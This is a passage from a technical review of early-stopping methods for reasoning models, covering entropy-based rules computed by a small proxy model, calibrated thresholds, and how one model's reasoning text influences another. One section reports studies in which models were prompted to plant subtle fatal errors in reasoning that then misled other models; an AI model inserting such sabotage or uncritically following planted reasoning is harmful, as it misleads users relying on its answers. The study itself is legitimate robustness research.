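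Software can also measure uncertainty by sampling K answers at each point in the reasoning and counting the distinct ones, then stop the reasoning when all K agree. This requires no probabilities, so in principle it would work directly on a closed model if the interface let users force an answer from partial reasoning. If a proxy is used, it has to generate the samples itself. Wang and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32 samples and found that the method worked well only with 16 or more.

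Eight samples are too few. Suppose the model would give a different answer one time in five. Eight samples then all agree 17% of the time, and sixteen only 3%. If this rate holds for ten paragraphs, with a check after each, the chance of stopping too early is about 84% with eight samples and 25% with sixteen. Taking more samples solves the problem, but can use more tokens than early exit saves.

A variant that uses less compute takes one answer at each point and counts how many times in a row the answer has stayed the same. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, this method scored 53.8%, almost the same as EAT. It did better than EAT under their own stopping rule, which looks for recent change, because EAT hardly changes once the model is confident.

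In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split reasoning texts into segments that each contained an answer, had another model mark each answer right or wrong, and trained a probe to predict those marks from the writing model's activations at the end of each segment. On new questions from the same source, the probe's AUROC was always above 0.7, and it was above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on school arithmetic problems still reached 0.80 on harder mathematics, but only 0.56 on logic puzzles, little better than guessing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a trained classifier can beat EAT if it generalizes well. But an outsider can't use this kind of probe on a closed model, because they can't see its activations.

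For a closed model, EAT's main advantage is therefore that it takes little compute. The evidence doesn't show that it is the most accurate measure. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, found that no single measure saved the most tokens at every tolerated error rate.

### What the authors cannot explain

Wang and colleagues list three questions that their decomposition leaves open. One is whether the first token settling causes the rest of the answer to settle. It might, if the first token works like a choice of plan that the later tokens follow, but something earlier in the reasoning could equally cause both to settle.

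They also don't know why uncertainty about the answer falls as the reasoning goes on, but they suggest training as a possible reason. Developers train reasoning models to be right on a single try, and a model can only do that every time if all its sampled answers agree. Other researchers have described the same effect as a loss of diversity, which is a drawback in creative writing.

The third question is why a low EAT goes with a high Pass@1. A model could settle on wrong answers as firmly as on right ones, and the decomposition would still hold. The models in these experiments were usually right when they were confident, and Wang and colleagues cannot say which part of training produced this. The link is harder to explain when a proxy measures EAT, because the proxy's confidence then has to predict whether a different model is right.

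## Deciding when to stop the closed model, and how well it worked

EAT tends to fall and then settle as a model works out its answer. Wang and colleagues therefore track how much EAT has varied over recent paragraphs and stop the reasoning once the variation is small. This rule saved tokens on mathematics problems that the models could mostly solve, but not on a full set of harder science questions. Later work by other researchers suggests that a simple token limit is hard to beat.

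### The stopping rule

The user first chooses a maximum number of reasoning tokens T, a window parameter α between 0 and 1, and a threshold δ. The software sets a running mean M and a running variance V to 0, then repeats these steps:

1. The closed model writes one more paragraph, and the software adds it to the reasoning so far.
2. The proxy reads the question and the reasoning, and the software computes EAT.
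3. The software updates the mean: M ← (1 − α)M + α·EAT.
4. It updates the variance, using the new mean: V ← (1 − α)V + α(EAT − M)².
5. It corrects the variance for having started at 0: V′ = V / (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ), where n is the number of paragraphs so far.
6. It leaves the loop if V′ is below δ, if the closed model has ended its reasoning by itself, or if the reasoning has reached T tokens.

The software then adds the end-of-thinking marker, and the closed model writes the answer. The proxy only affects when the software adds the marker. Today's interfaces to closed models mostly don't allow software to add it.

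The window parameter α is the weight of the newest reading. With α at 0.2, the latest paragraph counts for 20% of the running mean and the two before it for 16% and 12.8%, so the estimates mostly reflect the last five or so paragraphs. On MATH-500, Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 to 0.2 worked well in most cases.

The threshold δ sets how steady EAT has to be. A δ of 0.001 means recent readings typically lie within about 0.03 nats of the running mean. A smaller δ makes the model reason longer. Wang and colleagues use one δ for a whole set of questions, but the amount of reasoning still differs between questions because EAT settles sooner on easy ones.

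### A worked example

Step 5 corrects the variance for starting at 0, but the mean also starts at 0 and nothing corrects that. This has a surprisingly large effect. Suppose EAT has the same value c after every paragraph. The mean after n paragraphs is c(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ), so it is still c(1 − α)ⁿ short of the true value. Adding up the squared shortfalls with their weights gives V = c²(1 − α)ⁿ⁺¹(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ), and the correction removes the last factor:

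V′ = c²(1 − α)ⁿ⁺¹

V′ should be 0 for a constant, but when α is 0.2 it starts at 64% of c² and shrinks by a fifth with each paragraph as the mean rises towards c.

The pencil question gave an EAT of 1.28 nats when the proxy was unsure of the price and 0.17 when it was nearly certain. With α at 0.2 and δ at 0.001, the rule behaves like this:

| EAT | Paragraph at which the rule stops |
|---|---|
| 0.03 throughout | 1 |
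| 0.17 throughout | 15 |
| 1.28 throughout | 33 |
| 1.28 for ten paragraphs, then 0.17 | 41 |

If the proxy's uncertainty about the price stays as high as it was at paragraph 1, the rule stops the closed model at paragraph 33. If the uncertainty falls nearly to zero at paragraph 11, the rule stops the model later, at paragraph 41, because the drop in EAT counts as variation and takes about 30 paragraphs to fade. The rule therefore detects whether uncertainty is stable rather than whether it is low, although it slightly favours confident proxies because an EAT close to 0 is already close to the starting mean.

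In practice, an unsure proxy's EAT is rarely flat. If it fluctuates by more than about 0.04 nats around a steady level, V′ generally stays above 0.001 and the reasoning continues. The rule therefore depends on EAT fluctuating when the proxy is unsure, as it usually did in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Correcting the mean as well would not be enough to fix the rule. After one paragraph, the corrected mean would equal the first reading and the variance would be 0, so the rule would stop the model there on every question. The start-up delay prevents this, though requiring a minimum number of paragraphs would do so more transparently. The delay's length depends heavily on α. If EAT stays constant at 1.28, the rule stops the model at paragraph 14 when α is 0.4, and at paragraph 736 when α is 0.01. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results at 0.01 to an overly long averaging window, but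 the start-up delay may have contributed.

### Savings on open models

The main experiments used two DeepSeek reasoning models, one with 8 billion parameters and the other a Llama model with 70 billion. For each, Wang and colleagues measured EAT with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the 8-billion-parameter model. They tested the rule at 40 values of δ and compared it with stopping the reasoning on every question after the same number of tokens, using 40 limits from 250 to 10,000 tokens.

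On MATH-500 and AIME-2025, the rule cut token use by 12 to 22% without lowering accuracy. The comparison includes the 8-billion-parameter model measuring its own EAT, so this range is not specific to separate proxies.

The 1.5-billion-parameter proxy could also stop the Llama model, which is more than 45 times its size, and did better than a fixed limit. The savings were smaller than with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model because, Wang and colleagues explain, that model is newer, writes more for each question and overthinks more. How much a customer saves therefore depends on how much unnecessary reasoning the closed model writes, as well as on the proxy.

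A further test on the same two datasets used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters as the reasoning model. Stopping by EAT beat the fixed limit whether EAT was computed with the reasoning model itself, the 1.5-billion-parameter proxy or the 8-billion-parameter proxy. The rule also beat the fixed limit in an analysis of the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 that counted each EAT check as one extra token.

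### The test with Claude 3.7

Wang and colleagues tried the rule on one closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while its interface still returned the full reasoning text. They sent it the first eight questions of AIME-2025 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The text arrived in blocks of about five tokens. After every 20 blocks, or about 100 tokens, they computed EAT on their own hardware, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They set α to 0.2 and δ to 0.001.

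A question counted as solvable if Claude's answer was correct after all of its reasoning. The rule would have stopped Claude early on every solvable question except the seventh, each time at least a minute before Claude actually finished.

Checking whether an early answer would have been right required asking Claude for answers at many points in its reasoning. This cost 20 to 30 dollars per question, so the experiment covered only eight questions and took one answer at each point, compared with 128 in the experiments on open models.

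The test is good evidence that a small local model can keep up with a closed model's text and choose a stopping point before the reasoning ends. But eight questions are far too few to estimate how often an early stop would lose a correct answer, and a single correct answer at the stopping point could be luck. The test also didn't compare the rule with a fixed token limit. If EAT were read every 100 tokens and stayed at 1.28, the start-up delay alone would make the rule stop the reasoning after about 3,300 tokens, so on long texts the rule can save time simply by acting as a limit.

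The proxy was also good at these problems. Xu and colleagues found that the same Qwen3 model scored 81% on AIME-2025 with its own full reasoning. So the Claude result may not carry over to questions well beyond the proxy's ability.

### How far to trust the savings

Wang and colleagues simulated stopping the open models early. They generated one long reasoning text for each question, stored it, and then worked out where the rule would have stopped and how accurate the answers were at that point. Using a simulation makes little difference, because measuring EAT does not change what the reasoning model writes, and a live run that produced the same text would stop in the same place.

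Having only one text per question is a bigger weakness. AIME-2025 has 30 questions, so reasoning that happens to go well or badly on one question changes accuracy by about 3 points.

The comparison also makes the method look better than it would in practice, because it covers 40 thresholds on questions whose answers the researchers knew. A user has to choose one threshold in advance, and a value that suits MATH-500 may be too strict or too loose for their own questions.

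Stored texts also may not show what a model writes after the stop. Koh and colleagues found that inserting an end-of-thinking marker does not always end the reasoning, and they measured how much the models went on to write. They tested DEER, the trial-answer method of Yang and colleagues, but not EAT. On AIME problems, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept reasoning after starting about a quarter of its answers, and in those cases it typically wrote another 4,674 tokens before closing its reasoning a second time. It tended to write more when the stop had cut off more. A calculation that ignores those tokens overstates the saving. The "Final answer:" prefix should make continued reasoning less common.

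A customer may also have to pay to send the reasoning back to get the final answer. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) puts the price of re-sent text at about 25% of the price of new output, or about 2.5% if the company stores the text and charges less for reading it again. At 25%, stopping a question after 80% of its reasoning saves nothing, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Savings of 12 to 22% could easily disappear at that price, unless most of them come from a few questions that stop very early.

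### Questions on which the rule fails

For GPQA-Diamond, Wang and colleagues reported savings only on questions where Pass@1 reached 0.8 by the end of the reasoning. A user can't apply this filter because it requires the correct answers. On the full set, the rule was no better than a fixed token limit, and they say a fixed limit would be better for the kinds of questions the filter removes.

Many of those questions are too hard for the model. Its EAT keeps fluctuating, so V′ never falls below δ and the model writes until it reaches the 10,000-token maximum. Suppose 60 of 100 questions are solvable and stop after 4,000 tokens, while the other 40 run to 10,000. The average is 6,400 tokens per question. A fixed limit of 6,400 would use no more tokens and still leave enough room for every solvable question, because the adaptive rule's savings on those questions are offset by the long runs on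 questions the model gets wrong anyway.

On others, accuracy declines with more reasoning and is highest before EAT settles, so a rule that waits for stability stops too late.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, found more evidence of such declines. They stopped reasoning at random positions, sampled eight answers at each and found that accuracy fell at later positions by more than chance would explain. They also calculated that an ideal rule, given the correct answers and using the shortest sufficient limit for each question, would raise the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on mathematics and science questions from 74.9% to 85.8%. Some of that gain is luck, because the ideal rule gets another try at each limit. Still, a rule that stopped at the right moment could improve answers as well as save tokens.

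### Giving up on stalled reasoning

Wang and colleagues suggested stopping when progress stalls. *Conformal Thinking*, by Wang and colleagues with the same first author, develops this into a rule with two thresholds. The upper one stops the reasoning when a confidence score is high enough. The lower one rises as the model uses up its tokens and stops the reasoning if confidence hasn't kept up:

L = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−k(w − sB)))

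Here w is the number of tokens so far, B is the full budget, l and u are the lowest and highest values the threshold can take, k sets how steeply it rises, and s sets where it reaches the halfway point.

With a budget of 10,000 tokens, l = 0, u = 0.9, k = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the model needs a confidence of 0.04 to continue after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. If its confidence stays around 0.3, the rule stops the model after about 4,300 tokens. The user then has no trustworthy answer, but has saved 5,700 tokens and can send the question to a person or another model.

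Wang and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty using question sets with different shares of solvable questions. When three quarters were solvable, the lower threshold added little. When only half or a quarter were solvable, a rule with just the upper threshold used nearly the full budget, and adding the lower one reduced token use at similar accuracy. Solvable questions mostly ended at the upper threshold and unsolvable ones at the lower. Adding the lower threshold convincingly addresses the failure on unsolvable questions, but it helps less on questions where accuracy falls, because a model can remain confident throughout the decline.

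### Choosing the threshold from an acceptable error rate

A customer can choose a limit such as "at most 5% of questions stopped with a wrong answer" more easily than a δ of 0.001, and *Conformal Thinking* calculates thresholds from such a limit. The user collects questions with known answers and measures each candidate threshold's error rate on them. A threshold can have a low error rate on a small sample by luck, so the method adds a margin that grows as the sample shrinks. It then picks the threshold that wastes the fewest tokens among those whose error rate plus margin is within the limit. The method can compare several scores this way, including EAT.

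Wang and colleagues checked this on about 1,000 AIME problems, using 50 to set the thresholds and repeating the split 40 times. The error rate on the remaining problems stayed below the chosen limit with the margin, but exceeded it in many runs without the margin. The guarantee assumes that error rates only rise or only fall as a threshold increases, and setting the two thresholds separately weakens it slightly. The lower threshold did worse when the calibration problems needed much less reasoning than the later ones.

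Dong and colleagues define error differently. They count a question as lost only if the model would have answered it correctly with full reasoning but does not when stopped early. This measures the harm done by stopping, because it excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

Their test also shows how many calibration questions a guarantee requires. If a rule really loses 5% of questions, the chance that it loses none of 59 calibration questions is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So a user who wants 95% confidence that the rule loses at most 5% of questions needs at least 59 calibration questions, and the rule must lose none of them. With 100 calibration questions, it may lose one.

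Such a guarantee holds only for questions like those in the calibration set. When Dong and colleagues set a rule on one dataset and used it on another, it exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairs. Recalibrating on the new dataset fixed the problem in every pair. A customer would have to recalibrate when their questions change, and probably also when the company replaces its model.

In *LYNX*, Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025) seek a guarantee for a probe that reads the reasoning model's activations when the model writes words such as "wait". They report 40 to 65% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with accuracy at least as good as with full reasoning. However, their guarantee looks weaker than they state, because they set the threshold using only points at which stopping gave a correct answer. This ensures that the rule accepts most of the good stopping points,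 but does not limit how many bad ones it accepts.

### Tests by other researchers

Nobody outside the original team appears to have published a test of the exact EAT rule with a separate proxy. Lee and colleagues' comparison, described in the previous section, used its own version of EAT and measured it on the reasoning model. Dong and colleagues use a similar rule that stops when the entropy of a provisional answer is low, but it depends on the level of the entropy rather than its variance, and it also uses the reasoning model's own probabilities.

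Dong and colleagues compared several stopping methods across 15 combinations of open models and datasets, allowing each method to lose at most 5% of the questions. Their baseline, a fixed token limit that had passed the same statistical test, saved 20.5% of the tokens on average.

Besides entropy, the paper tests rules based on confidence, a jump in confidence, and repeated answers. Even when the procedure could choose among all four rules for each dataset, it saved less than the fixed limit in 13 of the 15 combinations. The four rules were at somewhat of a disadvantage because they had to share the allowance for statistical error. But a rule that sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer needs a very strict threshold to stay within 5%, so it stops the model too late to save much.

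One of the paper's examples shows the danger of relying on stability. A model had to work out someone's age in ten years, and the correct answer was 109. When interrupted after 0, 128, 256, 384, 512, 768 and 1,024 tokens, it answered 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. A rule that stops when two answers agree would have returned 99.

A trained rule did better than the four simple ones. It combined eight features, including the model's confidence, how long its answer had stayed the same, and how often it wrote words such as "wait". It saved 22.7% on average, only slightly more than the fixed limit, but the difference varied widely between tests. The trained rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed limit on mathematics with Qwen3 models, but 4 to 14 points less on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

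These results seem to conflict with the savings that Wang and colleagues found over a fixed limit, but the two groups used different rules and different tests. Wang and colleagues compared thresholds after the fact, while Dong and colleagues first required each rule to work on separate questions. Dong and colleagues' test is closer to a customer's situation, so it should probably carry more weight, at least until someone tests the exact EAT rule in the same way.

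Nguyen and colleagues did not run EAT either. Of the ten stopping methods they ran, DEER and EntroCut, which also uses entropy, were among the better ones, but both lost accuracy on mathematics and science questions.

| Model | Full reasoning | EntroCut | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 8 billion parameters | 74.9% | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2% | 70.0% | 68.6% |

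The methods that needed no training used their default settings, so tuning them for each model might reduce the losses. No method was always best, and most saved much less on programming tasks.

Xu and colleagues criticize rules that compare each reading with a threshold, because a brief dip in entropy can trigger them. They use CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a change in a series of measurements. It keeps a score that rises when an entropy reading is more typical of a confident model and falls when the reading is more typical of an uncertain one. The score can't fall below 0, and the rule stops the reasoning when the score reaches a set level. Suppose a reading of 0.17 adds 1, a reading of 1.28 subtracts 1 and the level is 4. The rule then stops the reasoning four paragraphs after EAT drops to 0.17, and never stops it if EAT stays at 1.28. This avoids the odd behaviour in the worked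 example.

In experiments with three open models, CUSUM averaged 63.1% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for DEER and 64.3% for full reasoning. CUSUM reportedly used 11.1% fewer tokens than full reasoning, although the reported average token counts give a saving of about 10%.

Early entropy readings can also be unreliable. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) repeated an earlier study that used falling entropy to identify accurate reasoning. The earlier study reported that the first two changes in entropy captured 76% of the accuracy difference found with the full series. In the repetition, they captured 22% to 56% in five of six combinations of model and dataset, and 85% in the other. In a seventh combination, the early readings pointed the wrong way.

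### Stopping when only text is available

Several of these methods need only a number that predicts whether stopping is safe, which a proxy could supply, but others need information from the closed model itself.

| Method | Usable with text alone? | Tested with a separate proxy? |
|---|---|---|
| EAT variance rule | Yes, with a proxy | Yes, on open models and eight Claude questions |
| Two thresholds with an error limit | Yes, with a proxy and questions with known answers | No |
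| CUSUM | Yes, if the proxy writes the trial answers | No |
| Trained rule of Dong and colleagues | Partly; the proxy would have to supply the probabilities | No |
| LYNX | No, it needs the closed model's activations | No |
| Fixed token limit | Yes, without a proxy | Not applicable |

All of these methods also depend on being able to get an answer from unfinished reasoning, though a fixed limit does so only if the user wants an answer when the model reaches it.

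An error limit remains valid when the score comes from a proxy, as long as the user calibrates it on the same pair of models and on similar questions. Calibration requires early answers from the closed model. The Claude test cost 20 to 30 dollars per question, so at that rate 59 questions would cost 1,180 to 1,770 dollars. Checking only a few thresholds should cost much less, because the user would not need an early answer at every point.

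*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) instead controls how often a system with a strict token budget submits a wrong answer. It needs only one run per question, but it uses the answer's token log-probabilities, which most current closed reasoning models don't return. A proxy could calculate its own log-probabilities for the answer, but the method would then need recalibration.

Customers can also ask for less reasoning. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested this with OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which have effort settings like those of closed models. They compared completed reasoning at low or medium effort with high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length. Answers at the lower settings were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. The comparison somewhat favours lower effort because the cutoff is set where the lower-effort run finished.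 High effort can still be more accurate if it runs to completion.

Carlon and colleagues prompted a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer. On MMLU-Pro, the prompt raised the model's accuracy with a 512-token cut-off from 59.7% to 63.5% and reduced its median reasoning length from 1,083 to 679 tokens. With a 2,048-token cut-off, the gain in accuracy was too small to be certain. Customers of a closed model can already use prompts and effort settings without a proxy, so a proxy-based stopping rule would have to save more than these methods do to be worth the trouble.

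## Why one model can use another model's reasoning text

A proxy-based stopping rule assumes that the proxy becomes more confident once the closed model's reasoning has gone far enough. But the proxy could be confident for three different reasons. Suppose it is sure of 8 euros after reading "Twelve pencils make four groups of three. Four times two is eight." It may have copied the 8 from the second sentence. If the text had ended after the first sentence, the proxy could still have finished the argument by multiplying four by two. Or it may have known the price from the question alone, in which case the text made no difference.

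The difference between these explanations matters more for some uses than for others. A proxy that copies may be enough for a customer who wants to cut off needless checking, because a copied answer at least shows that the closed model has stated one, but it gives very little evidence about whether that answer is right.

### Copying, continuing or already knowing

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tried to separate the three. Three open models, gpt-oss-20b and two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters, wrote the reasoning texts. Four weaker models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, read them. The questions came from the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions, MMLU-Pro, and ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out who lives in which house and fills in a table. On their own, the writers solved 70 to 84% of the AIME problems and the readers solved 16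 to 46%.

Cheng and colleagues cut each text into ten roughly equal parts and gave the readers the first part, then the first two, and so on. In one condition they closed the reasoning, so the reader had to answer at once. In the other they left it open, so the reader could continue it before answering. Each reader made five attempts at every point, and the researchers used its most common answer.

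With the complete text, the readers almost matched the writers' accuracy. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, where some of the gap seems to come from badly formatted answers. The more interesting result compares when each reader first got the right answer with when the text first stated it in full.

| Questions | Forced answers first correct before the text stated the answer | The same, with continued reasoning |
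|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | Not reported |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |

On AIME, the readers appear to copy their forced answers from the reasoning text. In 94.5% of cases, the first correct forced answer came at or after the point where the text stated the answer. When one of the Qwen3 models wrote the text, the four readers' accuracy curves were nearly identical, even though the best reader could solve about three times as many problems alone as the worst.

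On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the text stated the answer. The readers differed in accuracy before they had read any of the text, and their ranking changed little until near the end, so they could probably answer many of the questions without it. Some early correct answers may also be luck, since a reader that keeps switching between the ten options has several chances to pick the right one.

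ZebraLogic falls in between. When the readers first gave a correct forced answer, the text had stated an average of 82.8% of the entries in the solution table, so they copied most of the table and filled in the rest. When they could continue the reasoning, they needed only 37.7% of the entries.

Continued reasoning also helped on AIME, where 88.1% of first successes came before the answer appeared. That figure probably includes problems the reader could have solved without help. Better evidence comes from 494 cases in which the reader failed without any text but succeeded before the answer appeared. A language model classified what the text provided in each case: 235 texts mainly offered an approach, such as an equation to set up, 234 offered concrete intermediate results, and 25 were unclear. Cheng and colleagues checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 42.

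Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, are more pessimistic about partial arguments. They gave ten open models the first 20 to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning on mathematics problems that the model receiving it could solve at most once in eight attempts. On the problems that were this hard for all ten models, none got more than 9.2% right. Across each model's own set of hard problems, 18.6% of the partial texts already contained the correct answer, and the models sometimes rejected it.

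The two results can both be right. Li and Goyal's shared problems were far too hard for every reader, while Cheng and colleagues also counted problems that a reader had only just missed, and let it try again after each added part of the reasoning. A partial argument probably helps most when the problem is slightly too hard for the reader. A proxy much weaker than the closed model will more often get the answer only by copying it once it appears in the text.

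### What the proxy's certainty means

EAT works like the forced answers, because the proxy can't reason any further before the software measures EAT. On problems like those in AIME, a fall in EAT may therefore mean only that an answer has appeared in the text.

Early exit can still be useful if the proxy only copies an answer already stated in the reasoning text, because the customer wants to avoid paying for the checking that follows. Copying also takes little ability, so a small proxy may be enough. This partly addresses the concern that the Claude 3.7 test worked only because its proxy was good at AIME problems.

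If the proxy mostly detects a stated answer, a plain text search might do the same job with almost no computation. Cheng and colleagues searched the AIME texts for the correct number standing by itself to find where each text stated the answer. The share of texts that contained it closely tracked the readers' accuracy. The search can also match a number that appears by coincidence, such as an angle in a geometry problem. Such matches would place some answers too early in the text, making 94.5% somewhat too high and 88.1% somewhat too low.

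A customer doesn't know the correct number, so their search would have to look for any stated answer, such as a number after "the answer is". It would also find answers that the closed model later abandons. A sensible rule might stop the model once it has given the same answer three times in a row, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this. The nearest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that counting how long a forced answer had stayed the same worked almost as well as EAT. A text search would probably capture much of EAT's benefit on short numerical answers, so any test of a proxy should include it as a baseline. A proxy should help more when the text supports an answer without stating it in a fixed form, or mentions one only as a possibility ("if the answer were 204").

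How much uncertainty a proxy shows also depends on which model is the proxy. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, swapped reasoning texts among seven open models. The models had to judge how two sentences relate, such as whether the first implies the second. Each pair had been labeled by 100 people, who often disagreed. On one of the three question sets, the choice of text explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy. But the choice of model reading the text explained 83% of the variation in how closely the model's probabilities matched the people's votes.

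The text became the main influence on the top answer only late in the reasoning. It accounted for 4% of the variation in accuracy halfway through, 18% after seven tenths and 65% after nine tenths. Chen and colleagues attribute the final jump to the explicit conclusion that usually ends a reasoning text.

Two proxies may therefore favor the same answer after reading the same text but spread the remaining probability differently. EAT measures that spread, so a threshold chosen for one proxy may not work for another. The evidence is indirect, because Chen and colleagues measured distance from human votes rather than entropy, and they chose questions without a clear answer. On a mathematics problem, the proxy's own tendencies may affect the spread less.

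Most of what a reader gains from the text also seems to be about the problem rather than the model that wrote it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to one question about a passage and had to predict that model's answer to a second. Seeing Llama-3's reasoning raised the rate of exact predictions by 24.0 percentage points for Llama-3's answers and by an average of 18.2 points for other models' answers.

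Hong and Roth take the gap of about 6 points as a sign that reasoning also carries information specific to the model that wrote it. The gap overstates this effect because some models are harder to predict than others. The other two models' own reasoning improved predictions of their answers by an average of only 20.3 points, so using a model's own reasoning instead of another model's added about 2 points.

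### Stopping when several readers agree

Cheng and colleagues also tested a stopping rule that uses no probabilities. After each tenth of the text, several readers answer the question. When they all give the same answer, the rule stops the writer and returns that answer. A stricter version requires the readers to agree on the same answer twice in a row. If they never agree, the rule uses the answer they give after the complete text.

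The rule has an advantage with today's closed models: the readers supply the answer, so the customer doesn't have to force one from the closed model. The results on AIME were as follows, with accuracy relative to the writer's own full reasoning:

| Rule | Change in accuracy, forced answers | Reasoning used | Change in accuracy, continued reasoning | Reasoning used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers agree once | −27.0 points | 51% | −9.7 points | 41% |
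| Two readers agree twice running | −5.7 | 74% | −3.0 | 65% |
| Four readers agree once | −11.9 | 68% | −3.3 | 60% |
| Four readers agree twice running | +1.5 | 82% | −0.7 | 74% |

With forced answers, two readers agreeing once is a poor reason to stop, because stopping there saves half of the reasoning but lowers accuracy by 27 points. Waiting until four readers agree twice in a row saves only 18% of the reasoning but doesn't lower accuracy. Accuracy rises by 1.5 points, which is probably noise.

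The readers all read the same text, so their answers are not independent. If the text tentatively states a wrong answer, they can all copy it. When two readers first agreed, the text had already stated the correct answer in only 42% of cases. Waiting for a second agreement raised this to 82%, or to 92% with four readers.

The savings depended on the task. On ZebraLogic, stopping once four readers' forced answers agreed twice in a row used 94% of the reasoning, so it saved very little. On MMLU-Pro, the same rule used 67% and lost 2.8 points. Some of the MMLU-Pro figures for continued reasoning must be wrong. Two readers reportedly used 57% of the text when they had to agree once and 41% when they had to agree twice, but the stricter rule can never stop earlier than the looser one.

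All these figures come from stored texts and count only the writer's tokens. With four readers and five attempts each, every check requires 20 answers, or 20 new stretches of reasoning as well if the readers continue the reasoning. EAT saved a similar share of the reasoning in its own tests on mathematics, with far less compute per check. The tests differ too much for a close comparison, but checking agreement between readers would be competitive with EAT only if the readers used very little compute.

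### How wrong reasoning persuades a proxy

Models that follow correct reasoning from another model tend to follow wrong reasoning too. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five open models the same reasoning on 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, a test of calculating clinical values from patient notes. To limit copying, they had another model delete any sentences that stated the answer. Agreement between pairs of models rose from 25% to 66%.

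Much of this agreement was on wrong answers. The models' average accuracy was at most about 40%, whichever text they shared, and two models can't both be right more often than their average accuracy. So both models gave the same wrong answer in at least a quarter of all comparisons.

Reasoning text from a weak model can also make a stronger model less accurate. Without reasoning text, gpt-oss-20b answered 45% of the questions correctly, but this fell to 24% after it read the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The smaller model improved from 10% to 34% when it read the reasoning of QwQ-32B.

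Training can make a model's reasoning more persuasive without making it more reliable. Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on these questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Agreement among the models given its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. With a small Llama model, the same training improved both agreement and accuracy. Developers train closed reasoning models with similar methods, so a customer can't assume that an answer is more likely to be right because several proxies reach it from the same text.

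In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) had four models rewrite their own correct reasoning to include a subtle but fatal mistake. Seven models with 2 to 70 billion parameters then answered using the altered reasoning. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 49.2% of the time on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K and 27.9% of the time on science questions.

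The 49.2% is an average, and the rate varied widely by writer. Sabotaged texts from Phi-4-Reasoning misled the readers 77% of the time, while those from a DeepSeek-R1 model did so only 15% of the time, mainly because that model often declined to insert a mistake and returned correct reasoning. The average therefore understates how often a wrong text misleads a reader. However, the prompt told the readers to use "the logic provided", which discouraged them from checking it. A proxy that measures EAT cannot check the text either, because it receives the text as if it were its own finished reasoning.

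Larger models aren't necessarily harder to mislead. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, resisted the planted errors best on all four question sets, ahead of a Llama model five times its size. Li and Goyal found something similar when they inserted a passage about a different problem into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. On mathematics problems that all 15 of their models could reliably solve, average accuracy fell from 100% to 74.9%. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at mathematics, recovered 33% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98%.

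The models were most easily derailed when the foreign passage came at the start, before they had restated the question. Keeping the first paragraph of their own reasoning raised the recovery rate above 83.5% for all but two models. Software that feeds a proxy should therefore include the question and the opening of the closed model's text, even when it shortens the rest.

### Which writers and readers fit together

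Models seem to work best with reasoning text from their own family. *CoT-X* (2025) tested this with eight open models, four from DeepSeek and four from the Qwen3 family, on 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. Each model served as both writer and reader, for a total of 64 combinations. Reasoning text transferred more reliably within a family than between families. Between families, Qwen3 models did better with DeepSeek text than DeepSeek models did with Qwen3 text.

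This asymmetry may be due mostly to the Qwen3 models being much better at the exam, rather than to the texts. When each model used its own reasoning, the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters beat a DeepSeek model of similar size by more than 40 points. Qwen3 readers could have done well with DeepSeek texts because they could already answer more of the questions.

The gap between model families narrowed when a Qwen3 model first condensed the reasoning. Given only 64 tokens, reader models averaged 52% accuracy when the summarizer had chosen the important steps, compared with 37% when they received the first 64 tokens of the reasoning. So a summary can preserve much of the useful reasoning, at least when it is written to help another model answer. Closed models return summaries meant for human readers, which may leave out different things.

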